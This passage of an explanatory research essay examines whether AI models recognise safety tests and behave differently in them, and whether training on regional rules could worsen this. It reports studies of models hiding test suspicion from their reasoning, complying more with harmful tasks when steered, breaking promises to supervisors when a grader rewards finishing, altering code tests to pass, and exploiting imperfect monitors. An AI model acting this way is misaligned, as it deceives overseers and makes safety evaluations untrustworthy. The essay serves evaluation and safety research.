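Here *h* is a token's vector, and the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. The probe classifies the prompt as a test or as real use depending on whether the score is above or below a threshold.

Nguyen and colleagues built 480 probes, one for each combination of 80 layers and six training sets. The best probe scored 0.829 on a collection of questions labelled as tests or real use, and the one they used in later experiments scored 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517, and a classifier that used only prompt length scored 0.584. The probes' scores are probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best layers using the same collection.

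They then ran the probe on four existing sets of prompts for testing deception. It classed as tests all the prompts about insider trading, 94% of those about deliberate underperformance, and 81% of those involving role play. It classed 37% of the fourth set as tests. The prompts in that set are short and closer to real situations.

But a probe may be detecting the format of a test rather than its purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) took prompts from real use and rewrote them in the format of a benchmark, for example as multiple-choice questions. A standard probe misclassified 94.5% of them as tests. The error rate fell to 7.2% when the probe's training data separated format from purpose, so the model's activity seems to contain some information about purpose too. Neither probe classified the plain harmful requests in two safety benchmarks as tests.

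Nayan and colleagues found the same weakness when they asked models directly. When they separated format from purpose, the best score was only 0.622, and Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, barely better than guessing. Much of models' apparent ability to recognise tests therefore comes from recognising an exam-like layout. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that reacts to the layout will still behave differently in tests if tests have that layout and most real requests don't.

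In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told in their system prompt that they were deployed still indicated that they were in a test 15% to 55% of the time. Adding text written in the style of an AI researcher raised the rate by a further 13% to 27%.

### Mentioning the test

Nolan (October 2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and told the testers so. Developers now commonly measure test recognition by having another AI model read the reasoning a model writes before answering and flag any mention of a test.

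Most models rarely mention signs that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* covers six open-weight models and 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, with three answers to each prompt. For every model, at least 93.9% of the answers contained no sign of suspicion, although a probe could distinguish tests from real use in all six. The probe's scores barely correlated with whether the answers expressed suspicion. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test less than 5% of the time in every condition.

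A low rate of mentions doesn't mean that a model seldom recognises tests. The UK AI Security Institute compared two versions of Claude, and Anthropic published the results in a system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, give the figures:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
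|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Anyone who counted only spontaneous mentions would have concluded that the newer model was much less suspicious. The later question may have prompted some of the suspicion, but it could have done so in both versions, so it doesn't easily explain the increase.

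Donnelly and colleagues wanted to know whether probes could detect a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested. They trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it thought it was being tested, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They could then use the sign to identify which prompts the model had treated as tests. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to a multiple-choice exam, 5% of answers to a set of harmful requests and 14.8% of answers to real users' messages. When they told the model in the system prompt that the conversation was not a test, the rate fell below 1% on every set of prompts.

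The researchers tried ten probes and two other kinds of tool, all built without knowledge of the sign's meaning, to predict from the model's earlier activity whether the sign would appear. The best tool of each kind had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72. Developers therefore can't yet rely on such tools to catch suspicion that a model leaves out of its reasoning. However, the experiment used only one specially trained model. The model reacted mainly to exam questions and seldom marked harmful requests, so the experiment shows less about tests that use such requests.

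Some recent models mention being tested often enough to cause practical problems. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports, citing a 2026 Anthropic document, that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment. The model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. The paper also says that Google reported evaluation awareness in its own models in 2025.

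OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and should be considered alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. The trade news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. This figure is second-hand, depends on which tests Apollo used, and does not measure how often suspecting a test changed what the model did.

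### Strengthening and weakening the signal

To find out whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to change the suspicion and keep the task the same. Abdelnabi and Salem did this in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) by editing three open-weight models with about 32 billion weights each.

They first trained a probe on passages of the models' written reasoning, including some in which the models speculated about being tested. The probe classified 92.7% to 95.4% of new passages correctly. This task was easier than the one Nguyen and colleagues set, because the models had often already written about a test in the passages being classified.

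Abdelnabi and Salem then edited the 800 rows of weights closest to the probe's direction, adding or subtracting some of that direction to strengthen or weaken the signal. On a set of harmful requests, the model QwQ showed awareness of a test in 22.9% of its answers before the edit, 54.7% with the signal strengthened, and none with it weakened.

The compliance test used 150 harmful tasks, each written in two versions, one with a real name and one with an obvious placeholder. For example, a model might be asked to forge an academic transcript from Stanford University or from "Test University". The table shows how often each model carried out the tasks.

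| Model | Name in the task | Signal weakened | Unchanged model | Signal strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Real | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| QwQ | Placeholder | 53.0% | 69.7% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3 | Real | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 | Placeholder | 68.0% | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | Real | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen | Placeholder | 15.4% | 20.8% | 40.2% |

QwQ and Distill-Qwen did more of the harmful tasks when the signal was stronger, perhaps because a forged transcript seems harmless if the whole situation is an exercise. Tests that these models recognised would therefore make them look more dangerous than they are. Qwen3's compliance roughly doubled when the signal was weaker, so recognisable tests would make it look safer than it is. Strengthening the signal raised Qwen3's compliance by only two points, which could easily be chance with 150 tasks.

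On two other sets of harmful requests, however, an AI judge found no significant change in how often the edited models complied. Abdelnabi and Salem suspect that the judge missed partial compliance, but the large effects may also be specific to requests that involve using a tool. Changing hundreds of rows of weights could also affect more than the model's suspicion. The study is good evidence that the effect can go in opposite directions in different models, but its percentages may not apply to other tasks.

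Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 later in 2025. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), steering the model away from mentioning tests made it more likely, in some cases, to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. Some of its good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on suspecting that it was being tested.

### Telling a model that it is being tested

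An easier experiment is to add a sentence about testing to the prompt. On average, this made little difference in the largest such study here. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open-weight models 200 harmful requests with different introductions, and an AI judge decided how often the models complied:

| Introduction | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |
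| This is a real situation | 12.2% |

The models complied less when told about a grader, and slightly less still when told that the situation was real. If they had been behaving well only for the grader, telling them the situation was real should have made them comply more. Both statements may simply have made the request sound more serious.

Individual models differed widely from the average. One of these two introductions cut a single model's compliance by 44.3 points. Another introduction, which called the situation hypothetical, raised a small Qwen model's compliance by 30.1 points but barely changed the average. Still, only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and introduction had a statistically significant effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Sheshadri and others in which, similarly, only five of 25 models had a compliance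 gap of more than 1%.

Garg and colleagues found a larger effect. They gave four open-weight models 199 harmful requests in English and five Indian languages. Adding a note that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation raised refusals by 13.8 percentage points on average, and refusals rose in every model and language. The increase was 10.6 points in English and 14.4 in the Indian languages. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 3.9 points.

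Refusals rose by 2.5 points when the note said the company logged responses to improve the service, and by 7.1 points when it said a safety team would check them against usage policies. The larger rise could be a reaction to being tested, but mentioning usage policies may also remind a model to follow them.

Garg and colleagues compared these notes with a prompt that had no note. They didn't test a note stressing that the situation was real, which in the other study reduced compliance at least as much as mentioning a grader did. Any note that makes a request sound serious might therefore produce some of the 13.8 points. The two studies also used different models, and Garg and colleagues' were mostly larger.

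Leading models can react strongly too. *Value Leakage* (2026) examines how models' own values bias their answers without the models saying so. A note that the task was an evaluation greatly reduced this bias, which almost disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed direction in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A tester who made the purpose of the test obvious could have missed the bias. The note also made almost all the models mention the evaluation more often.

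A model may respond to a test differently even without a note saying it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Deckenbach and others suggesting that models score as safer when they have learned in training how tests are designed, even if they don't mention a test. A prompt that sounds realistic might not prevent this if the model has read about that kind of test.

### Siding with the grader

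During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what the grader was built to reward, such as writing working code. The model may instead learn to work out what the grader will score highly and produce that. The two are hard to tell apart as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended.

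*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), published by Apollo Research and OpenAI in July 2026, describes a way to separate them. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a training run that focused on abilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, about what different parties wanted. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and for a second copy, the preferences were swapped.

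A model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style might adopt that style because it assumes that users like it too. The swap rules out this explanation, because in the documents users then want the opposite. The researchers put the preferences in documents rather than in the prompt, partly because models could recognise the set-up as a test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code in the user's style.

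Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more often than earlier ones did, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. This trend was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Choices between other parties changed much less, which makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

The researchers also tested the honesty of two copies of the model. Each had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it could finish the task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

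| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty therefore depended largely on what it had learned about the grader. It would have looked very honest in a test that it expected to reward honesty. But the experiment didn't vary whether the model thought it was in a test or in real use, so it doesn't show what the model would do when it expected no grading.

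Training that rewards cheating seems to make models adapt more to a grader's preferences. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks that they learned to pass by altering the tests of their code. The trained version of gpt-oss-120b shifted its coding style towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 15 points in the trained version and 2 in the original.

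The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the public version of o3 had safety training that these versions lacked. But newer models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports internal signs of attention to a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, such unmentioned reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic weakened the internal signal for graders, the model's behaviour changed and its scores fell. These measurements come from training, so they don't show how often the released models act on guesses about a grader when people use them.

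## Whether training on regional rules makes tests less reliable

A regional rule can make a company's tests misleading in two ways. The tests may leave out a region where the model behaves badly, which can happen without any change in the model. Testers can deal with this fairly easily. Training on the rule might also teach the model to adjust to its surroundings more broadly, including to signs of a test. That would be much harder to deal with, but one step in the argument that it would happen has almost no direct evidence.

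### Tests run mostly in one region

Suppose a model complies with 1% of harmful requests in region A and 20% in region B. The company draws 95% of its test requests from region A, but real requests come equally from both regions.

test average = 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

true rate = 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%

The true rate is more than five times the test result, even though within each region the model behaves the same in tests as in use.

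The company could correct this with data it already has. In 10,000 tests, it would see 95 harmful answers to the 9,500 requests from region A and 100 to the 500 from region B. Comparing the regions would make the problem obvious. Weighting each region's results by its share of real use would give an estimated harmful-answer rate of 10.5%, with a margin of error of just under two percentage points.

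This works only if the company tests every region that matters. Suppose a failure affects 4.3% of answers in one region and none elsewhere. (The model trained on poisonous fish recipes gave bad answers to one maritime question at that rate.) The chance that none of *n* prompts from the affected region triggers the failure is 0.957^*n*, which falls below 5% at 69 prompts. A tester who doesn't know which of fifty regions has the failure needs 69 prompts in each, or 3,450 in total. Drawing prompts at random from all fifty takes about as many.

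A large developer can easily run 3,450 prompts, but they cover only one kind of request. Testing a hundred kinds would take 345,000 prompts. The tester might also see one bad answer among thousands and dismiss it as a fluke.

Uneven testing could also make the region a clue that a request is a test. In the example, if tests and real requests were equally common, 66% of requests from region A would be tests, but only 9% of those from region B. A model has no obvious way to learn such figures exactly, but it might learn them roughly, because its training data probably includes many public benchmarks, and most of those are in English.

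### The argument in four steps

Comparing regions doesn't help if the model behaves differently in the tests themselves. If it complied with 20% of real harmful requests from region B but only 1% of test requests from there, every regional result would be 1%, and the true overall rate would still be 10.5%. The argument that regional training makes this more likely has four steps:

1. Training on a regional rule rewards a model for working out its setting from clues.
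2. That habit carries over to other features of the setting.
3. One of those features is whether someone is testing the model.
4. Behaviour that matters for safety then varies with it.

Training a regional rule into a model's weights rewards the model for inferring the country, almost by definition. If the right answer depends on the country and the prompt doesn't state it, the model can score well only by inferring it. It is less clear how much this training adds to the model's ability to do so, since Llama 3.3 could already guess many users' countries from their messages. A rule in the serving layer provides no such reward, because the model never has to apply it.

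The argument is weakest on whether the habit carries over to unrelated features of a model's setting. No study seems to have trained a model on location and then measured how it responds to such a feature. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) offers some indirect support. It used games where a familiar key usually opens a chest but sometimes doesn't. Reinforcement learning taught the models to switch tools when the usual one failed, and this skill carried over to new problems. There, training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible play. But when switching was rarely useful in the training games, the models relied on the key more and did worse than before training.

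So training can teach a general skill if the skill succeeds often enough. But the new problems were of the same kind as the old ones, and recognising a safety test is very different from recognising a country. In the experiments on conditional misalignment and context confusion, fine-tuning mostly affected related inputs, such as other questions about the sea. Training on regional rules might likewise affect only questions connected with the country.

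The claims about tests have better evidence, but it comes from models that nobody deliberately trained on regional rules. Models can often recognise tests, and changing a model's internal signal that it is being tested can change how often it complies with harmful requests, though the direction differs between models. Tests can therefore mislead even without regional training. The argument depends on regional training making the problem worse, and nobody has measured whether it does.

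*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect safety behaviour to depend on context. It analyses an agent that is rewarded for finishing a task and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. The agent gains on average from breaking the rule whenever the extra reward exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If breaking the rule adds 3 points and the penalty is 10, the agent gains as long as the monitor catches fewer than 30% of violations.

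Baum argues that separate safety training may not solve this, because an agent that can tell safety training from ordinary tasks can learn to obey the rules only in safety training. Practice at telling settings apart could make that easier. But this analysis of incentives doesn't show how often real training produces such an agent.

### Which habits spread in reinforcement learning

Whether a model learns a general habit or a narrow trick depends partly on how it is trained. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring what makes some traits more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks.

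A trait can spread even if nobody means to reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A separate trait spread in runs set up to make it more common among good actions, and declined in runs set up to make it more common among bad ones. The Price equation, which biologists use to relate a trait's spread to reproductive success, tracked these changes exactly when reward took the place of reproduction.

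How training changes a behaviour also depends on how common the behaviour was beforehand. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes predicting these changes from how common behaviours were before reinforcement learning and how much reward they brought. A related equation predicted the reward itself. With one constant fitted on a single run, its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

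In a simplified model of this kind, each round of training multiplies the odds of a behaviour by a fixed factor. If that factor is 1.05, a behaviour that starts in 1% of answers takes about 94 rounds to reach 50%, while one that starts in 10% takes about 45. Since models already infer a good deal about their users, a habit of inferring the setting might spread fairly quickly if it brought extra reward.

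A model trained on one rule for one country would probably gain little from a general habit of working out its setting and adjusting to it, because it could do just as well by learning that a mention of rupees calls for a certain answer. With hundreds of rules across dozens of countries, the general habit would help with all of them, while a cue like rupees would help with only one. If the framework is right, a company that trains in many regional rules therefore has more reason to worry that its tests are unreliable. This is an inference, because none of these studies measured such a habit.

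Evidence on the most worrying general habit, seeking reward, is also mixed. Later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided with their grader more often than earlier ones did. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the o3 result, because it was a project for a training course and tested a different model.

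Good behaviour can also spread beyond the situations a model was trained on. OpenAI reported in 2026 that training a model on beneficial traits, such as planning for what might go wrong, improved its results on alignment tests outside the training examples and made it harder to steer into bad behaviour. Training on a regional rule might conceivably have a similar effect if the model learns to be careful about local law.

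### Volkswagen and Uber

Products have behaved differently in tests before, though in the best-known cases people designed them to do so. Volkswagen installed software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software detected tests partly by tracking the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers in a laboratory.

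More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed this. Researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads, where emissions were far higher than in the laboratory. Regulators then investigated, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted using the software. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* lists affected models from as early as 2009, so the cars had passed official tests for years.

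Uber used location to hide a violation of Apple's rules. The company had been secretly tagging iPhones so it could identify them even after their owners deleted its app and erased the phones. According to Isaac (2017), in *Uber’s C.E.O. Plays With Fire*, a New York Times report, chief executive Travis Kalanick told engineers to draw a geofence around Apple's headquarters in Cupertino, California. The app then hid the tagging code from people inside that area, where Apple reviewed apps.

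Apple engineers outside Cupertino noticed anyway, and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, confronted Kalanick in early 2015. *Uber Denies Tracking Users Who Have Deleted the Ride-Hailing App* (Lui, 2017) reports that Uber later denied tracking individuals who had deleted the app and said it used the technique to prevent fraud. In China, for instance, some drivers had been earning bonuses from rides they requested themselves.

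The Uber case shows how easily a rule about location can become a rule about testing when the testers all work in one place. Much of the safety testing of leading models happens in a few cities, such as San Francisco and London. If a model behaved better for users who seemed to be in those cities, testers there would overestimate how well it behaves elsewhere, whether or not anyone intended this.

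Both discoveries came from observing the product in a setting that it did not treat as a test. Investigators could also find code that someone had written to make the product behave differently when tested. If a model learned to do this in training, there would be no such code to find, and perhaps no one would know about the behavior.

### What passing a test can establish

Some recent theoretical work explains why more testing in the same conditions doesn't solve this problem. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers two models that behave identically in every situation a test covers but differently in some situations outside it. The proof has three assumptions:

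- The test covers a finite set of situations.
- Models can act on clues that correlate with being tested.
- Among the possible models, at least two behave alike throughout the test and differently elsewhere.

The two models are then equally likely to produce any given set of test results, so no way of scoring the results can tell them apart, even if the test is repeated.

The conclusion follows directly from the last assumption. A similar argument applies to any finite test, including one on a machine that can't recognise tests. Even a bridge that has carried a thousand lorries could logically collapse under the next. The theorem shows that confidence about untested conditions has to come from something besides the test results, such as knowledge of how the developer trained the model. It doesn't show how likely a model is to be badly behaved. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests remain useful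 for finding failures and measuring behaviour in the conditions they cover.

In an example from the paper, an agent has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. Guardrails mark the safe path in all 1,000 test layouts, but are present only half the time in real use. Three different agents pass every test. The first avoids lava with or without guardrails. The second depends on the guardrails and makes mistakes when they are missing. The third stays on the safe path when there are guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save steps.

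The second and third agents fail for different reasons: one is fragile, and the other pursues a different aim when the guardrails are gone. Test results can't distinguish them either. Nor would test results show whether a model that behaved worse in an unfamiliar region had learned too little about that region or had learned that nobody checks there.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ between tests and use:

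*V* ≤ √(2 × *I*)

*V* is the largest possible difference in the probability of any behaviour between tests and real use. *I* is how much information the available clues give about whether the model is being tested or is in real use. If the two are equally likely, *I* is 0 when the clues give no information and about 0.69 when they identify the situation with certainty.

For the guardrails, *I* is about 0.22, so the formula allows a difference of up to 66 percentage points. This limit is rather loose, because the guardrails are missing from half of the real layouts and none of the tests, and so could cause a difference of at most 50 points. Removing most of the clues may not be enough, because even if *I* fell to 0.01, the formula would still allow a difference of 14 points.

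Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to comply fully when a prompt clearly announced an evaluation but not when the context implied one less directly. The experiment showed that such a model is possible, but because the training was meant to produce this behavior, it doesn't show that regional training would do so by accident.

### Hiding clues from the model

If clues about the setting cause the problem, a developer could try to stop the model from using them. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tests a method called regime-blind fine-tuning. During training, a probe predicts the setting from the model's internal activity. The training adjusts the model to make the probe fail while preserving the model's performance on the task.

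The experiments used two open-weight models and covered three context-dependent failures: agreeing with a user because of who the user seemed to be, writing insecure code when a date-related trigger was present, and leaking memorised private data. The method reduced these failures with no measurable loss of usefulness.

The results were uneven, however. Undue agreement fell sharply once the pressure to hide the clue reached a moderate level. Insecure code became less common even though the probe could still detect the trigger, which suggests that the information remained elsewhere in the model or in another form. In some runs, a failure went away and then came back as the pressure increased. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method can make such behaviour harder to learn but can't guarantee its absence. The developer also has to know which clue to hide, so they can't target an accidental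 trigger that nobody has thought of.

A regional rule in the weights makes this method awkward to use, because the model needs to know the country to follow the rule. The developer could hide only the signs of testing and leave the signs of location, but some clues may be both. For example, an English exam question is a sign of a test and a weak sign of an English-speaking country. If the serving layer applies the rule instead, the developer can hide both kinds of clue, though answers about local matters will get somewhat worse.

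Developers can also remove clues from the tests. Companies increasingly use one AI model to investigate another before release, but these automated audits often look artificial. Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to conduct better audits in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above the 13.1 of the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. If the scale runs to 100, as their other scores suggest, even the improved audits were far from realistic. An auditor would also have to sound like users from many countries, or its tests might be realistic only for some countries.

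### A label instead of a clue

One objection to the whole argument is that models already infer their circumstances. They learn from text by people in many countries, and a useful assistant has to notice whether someone is asking about British or Indian tax. A few thousand examples of a regional rule might add very little to this ability. That makes it plausible that the effect is small, but doesn't show that it is zero.

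A developer can also avoid rewarding guesswork by putting a country label in the prompt and training the model to follow it. Learning to follow a label may be quite different from learning to search for hidden clues. If the developer discloses the label, outside testers can run the same request with each country's label and compare the answers, which is harder when the trigger is a combination of spelling, currency and time of day. However, a label can also affect answers that have nothing to do with the country.

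*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) uses labels of this kind to improve a model's behaviour even though the feedback used in training is often flawed. Each training example gets a label that describes the evaluator, including its biases. When people use the model, the label describes a better evaluator than any used in training.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B on political articles with a progressive or conservative slant. They trained some copies with labels naming the slant, some with no labels, and some with randomly assigned labels. They then told every copy to answer for an unbiased evaluator. Another AI model judged how even-handed the answers were on 1,350 new pairs of prompts.

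| Training | Even-handed answers |
|---|---|
| None | 82.0% |
| Slanted articles, no label | 49.8% |
| Slanted articles, random labels | 49.4% |
| Slanted articles, correct labels | 64.8% |

Correct labels therefore recovered a little under half of what the slanted training had lost. The judge may have favoured the style of the training articles, because a closely related model wrote them. The untrained model was still the most even-handed by a wide margin, so the method is useful mainly when a developer has to train on flawed data.

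The other experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B to check answers to simple sums. Correcting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how easily the evaluator could be swayed. Without a label, the two choices earned about the same on average, so training did little to favor honesty. With a label, the model could learn that honesty scored higher when the evaluator was strict. When given a label for an evaluator stricter than any in training, the model agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for the version trained without labels.

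That average combines very different results. The model learned to follow the label in six of nine training runs but stayed about as sycophantic as before in the other three. A company that ran the training only once could easily have got one of the failures.

These experiments partly weaken the case against regional training, because they show that making behaviour depend on a stated context can improve that behaviour. But they also support the claim that training rewards a model for using context that predicts the reward. The models with correct labels responded strongly to them, while the models with random labels hardly did. On the sums, the trained model became more sycophantic again when the label described a lenient evaluator.

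A test of such a model is informative only if it uses the same label as the public version. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse the method to optimise behaviour under weak oversight while keeping failures hidden. Inoculation prompting carries less of this risk in principle, since it is meant to break the link between bad training examples and normal use, whereas evaluator labels keep the link and are meant to use it to improve behaviour. The experiments on conditional misalignment showed that inoculation prompting doesn't always break the link completely.

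### The missing experiment

Researchers could settle much of this by training matched copies of one model on the same harmless rule. The rule might be how long a shop has to keep customer records, which differs between countries but is unrelated to safety. Each copy would see the same number of examples, so extra training alone could not explain a difference between them.

| Copy | How the rule works | What training teaches about country |
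|---|---|---|
| No regional rule | One general answer everywhere | Nothing |
| Serving layer | A filter changes the answer in one country | Nothing |
| Explicit label | The prompt states the country | To follow the label |
| Inferred clues | The prompt contains only hints, such as prices and place names | To work out the country |

The copy with no rule and the copy behind the filter should have identical weights. Any difference between their results would then have to come from the filter or from chance, so comparing them gives the researchers a check on their method. It would also be worth training a copy with random country labels, as Harris and colleagues did, to see whether just having labels in the prompts affects the results.

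The researchers would first check whether each copy followed the rule in countries and wordings that were not in its training data. To test directly whether the habit carries over, they would then change features unrelated to location, such as whether the user was a paying customer, and see whether the copy trained on inferred clues responded more than the others. Measuring test recognition would also help, using questions that separate a test's purpose from its layout.

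The most important thing to compare would be how much each copy's behaviour differs between tests and real use. The researchers could give each copy the same harmful requests twice, once in the style of a standard safety test and once in the style of real conversations. Imitation conversations may still contain signs that they are tests, so a company would get a better answer by placing some of the requests among real traffic, with suitable safeguards.

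The gap might be small. Suppose the copy without a rule complied with 5% of harmful requests in both settings, while the copy trained on inferred clues complied with 5% in tests and 7% in use. By a standard calculation, the researchers would need about 4,100 answers from each copy in each setting for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting that many is feasible, but they would also have to repeat the training several times, because results can vary as much between runs as they did in the experiment with sums. They should test both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with one regional rule and with a hundred, since the December framework predicts that variety matters.

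If only the copy trained to infer the country from clues showed a larger gap, developers could keep training in regional rules but state the country openly. If the labelled copy also showed a larger gap, that would be a reason to keep such rules out of the weights. If the gap were the same in every copy, the main danger would be testing in too few places, which companies can already fix.
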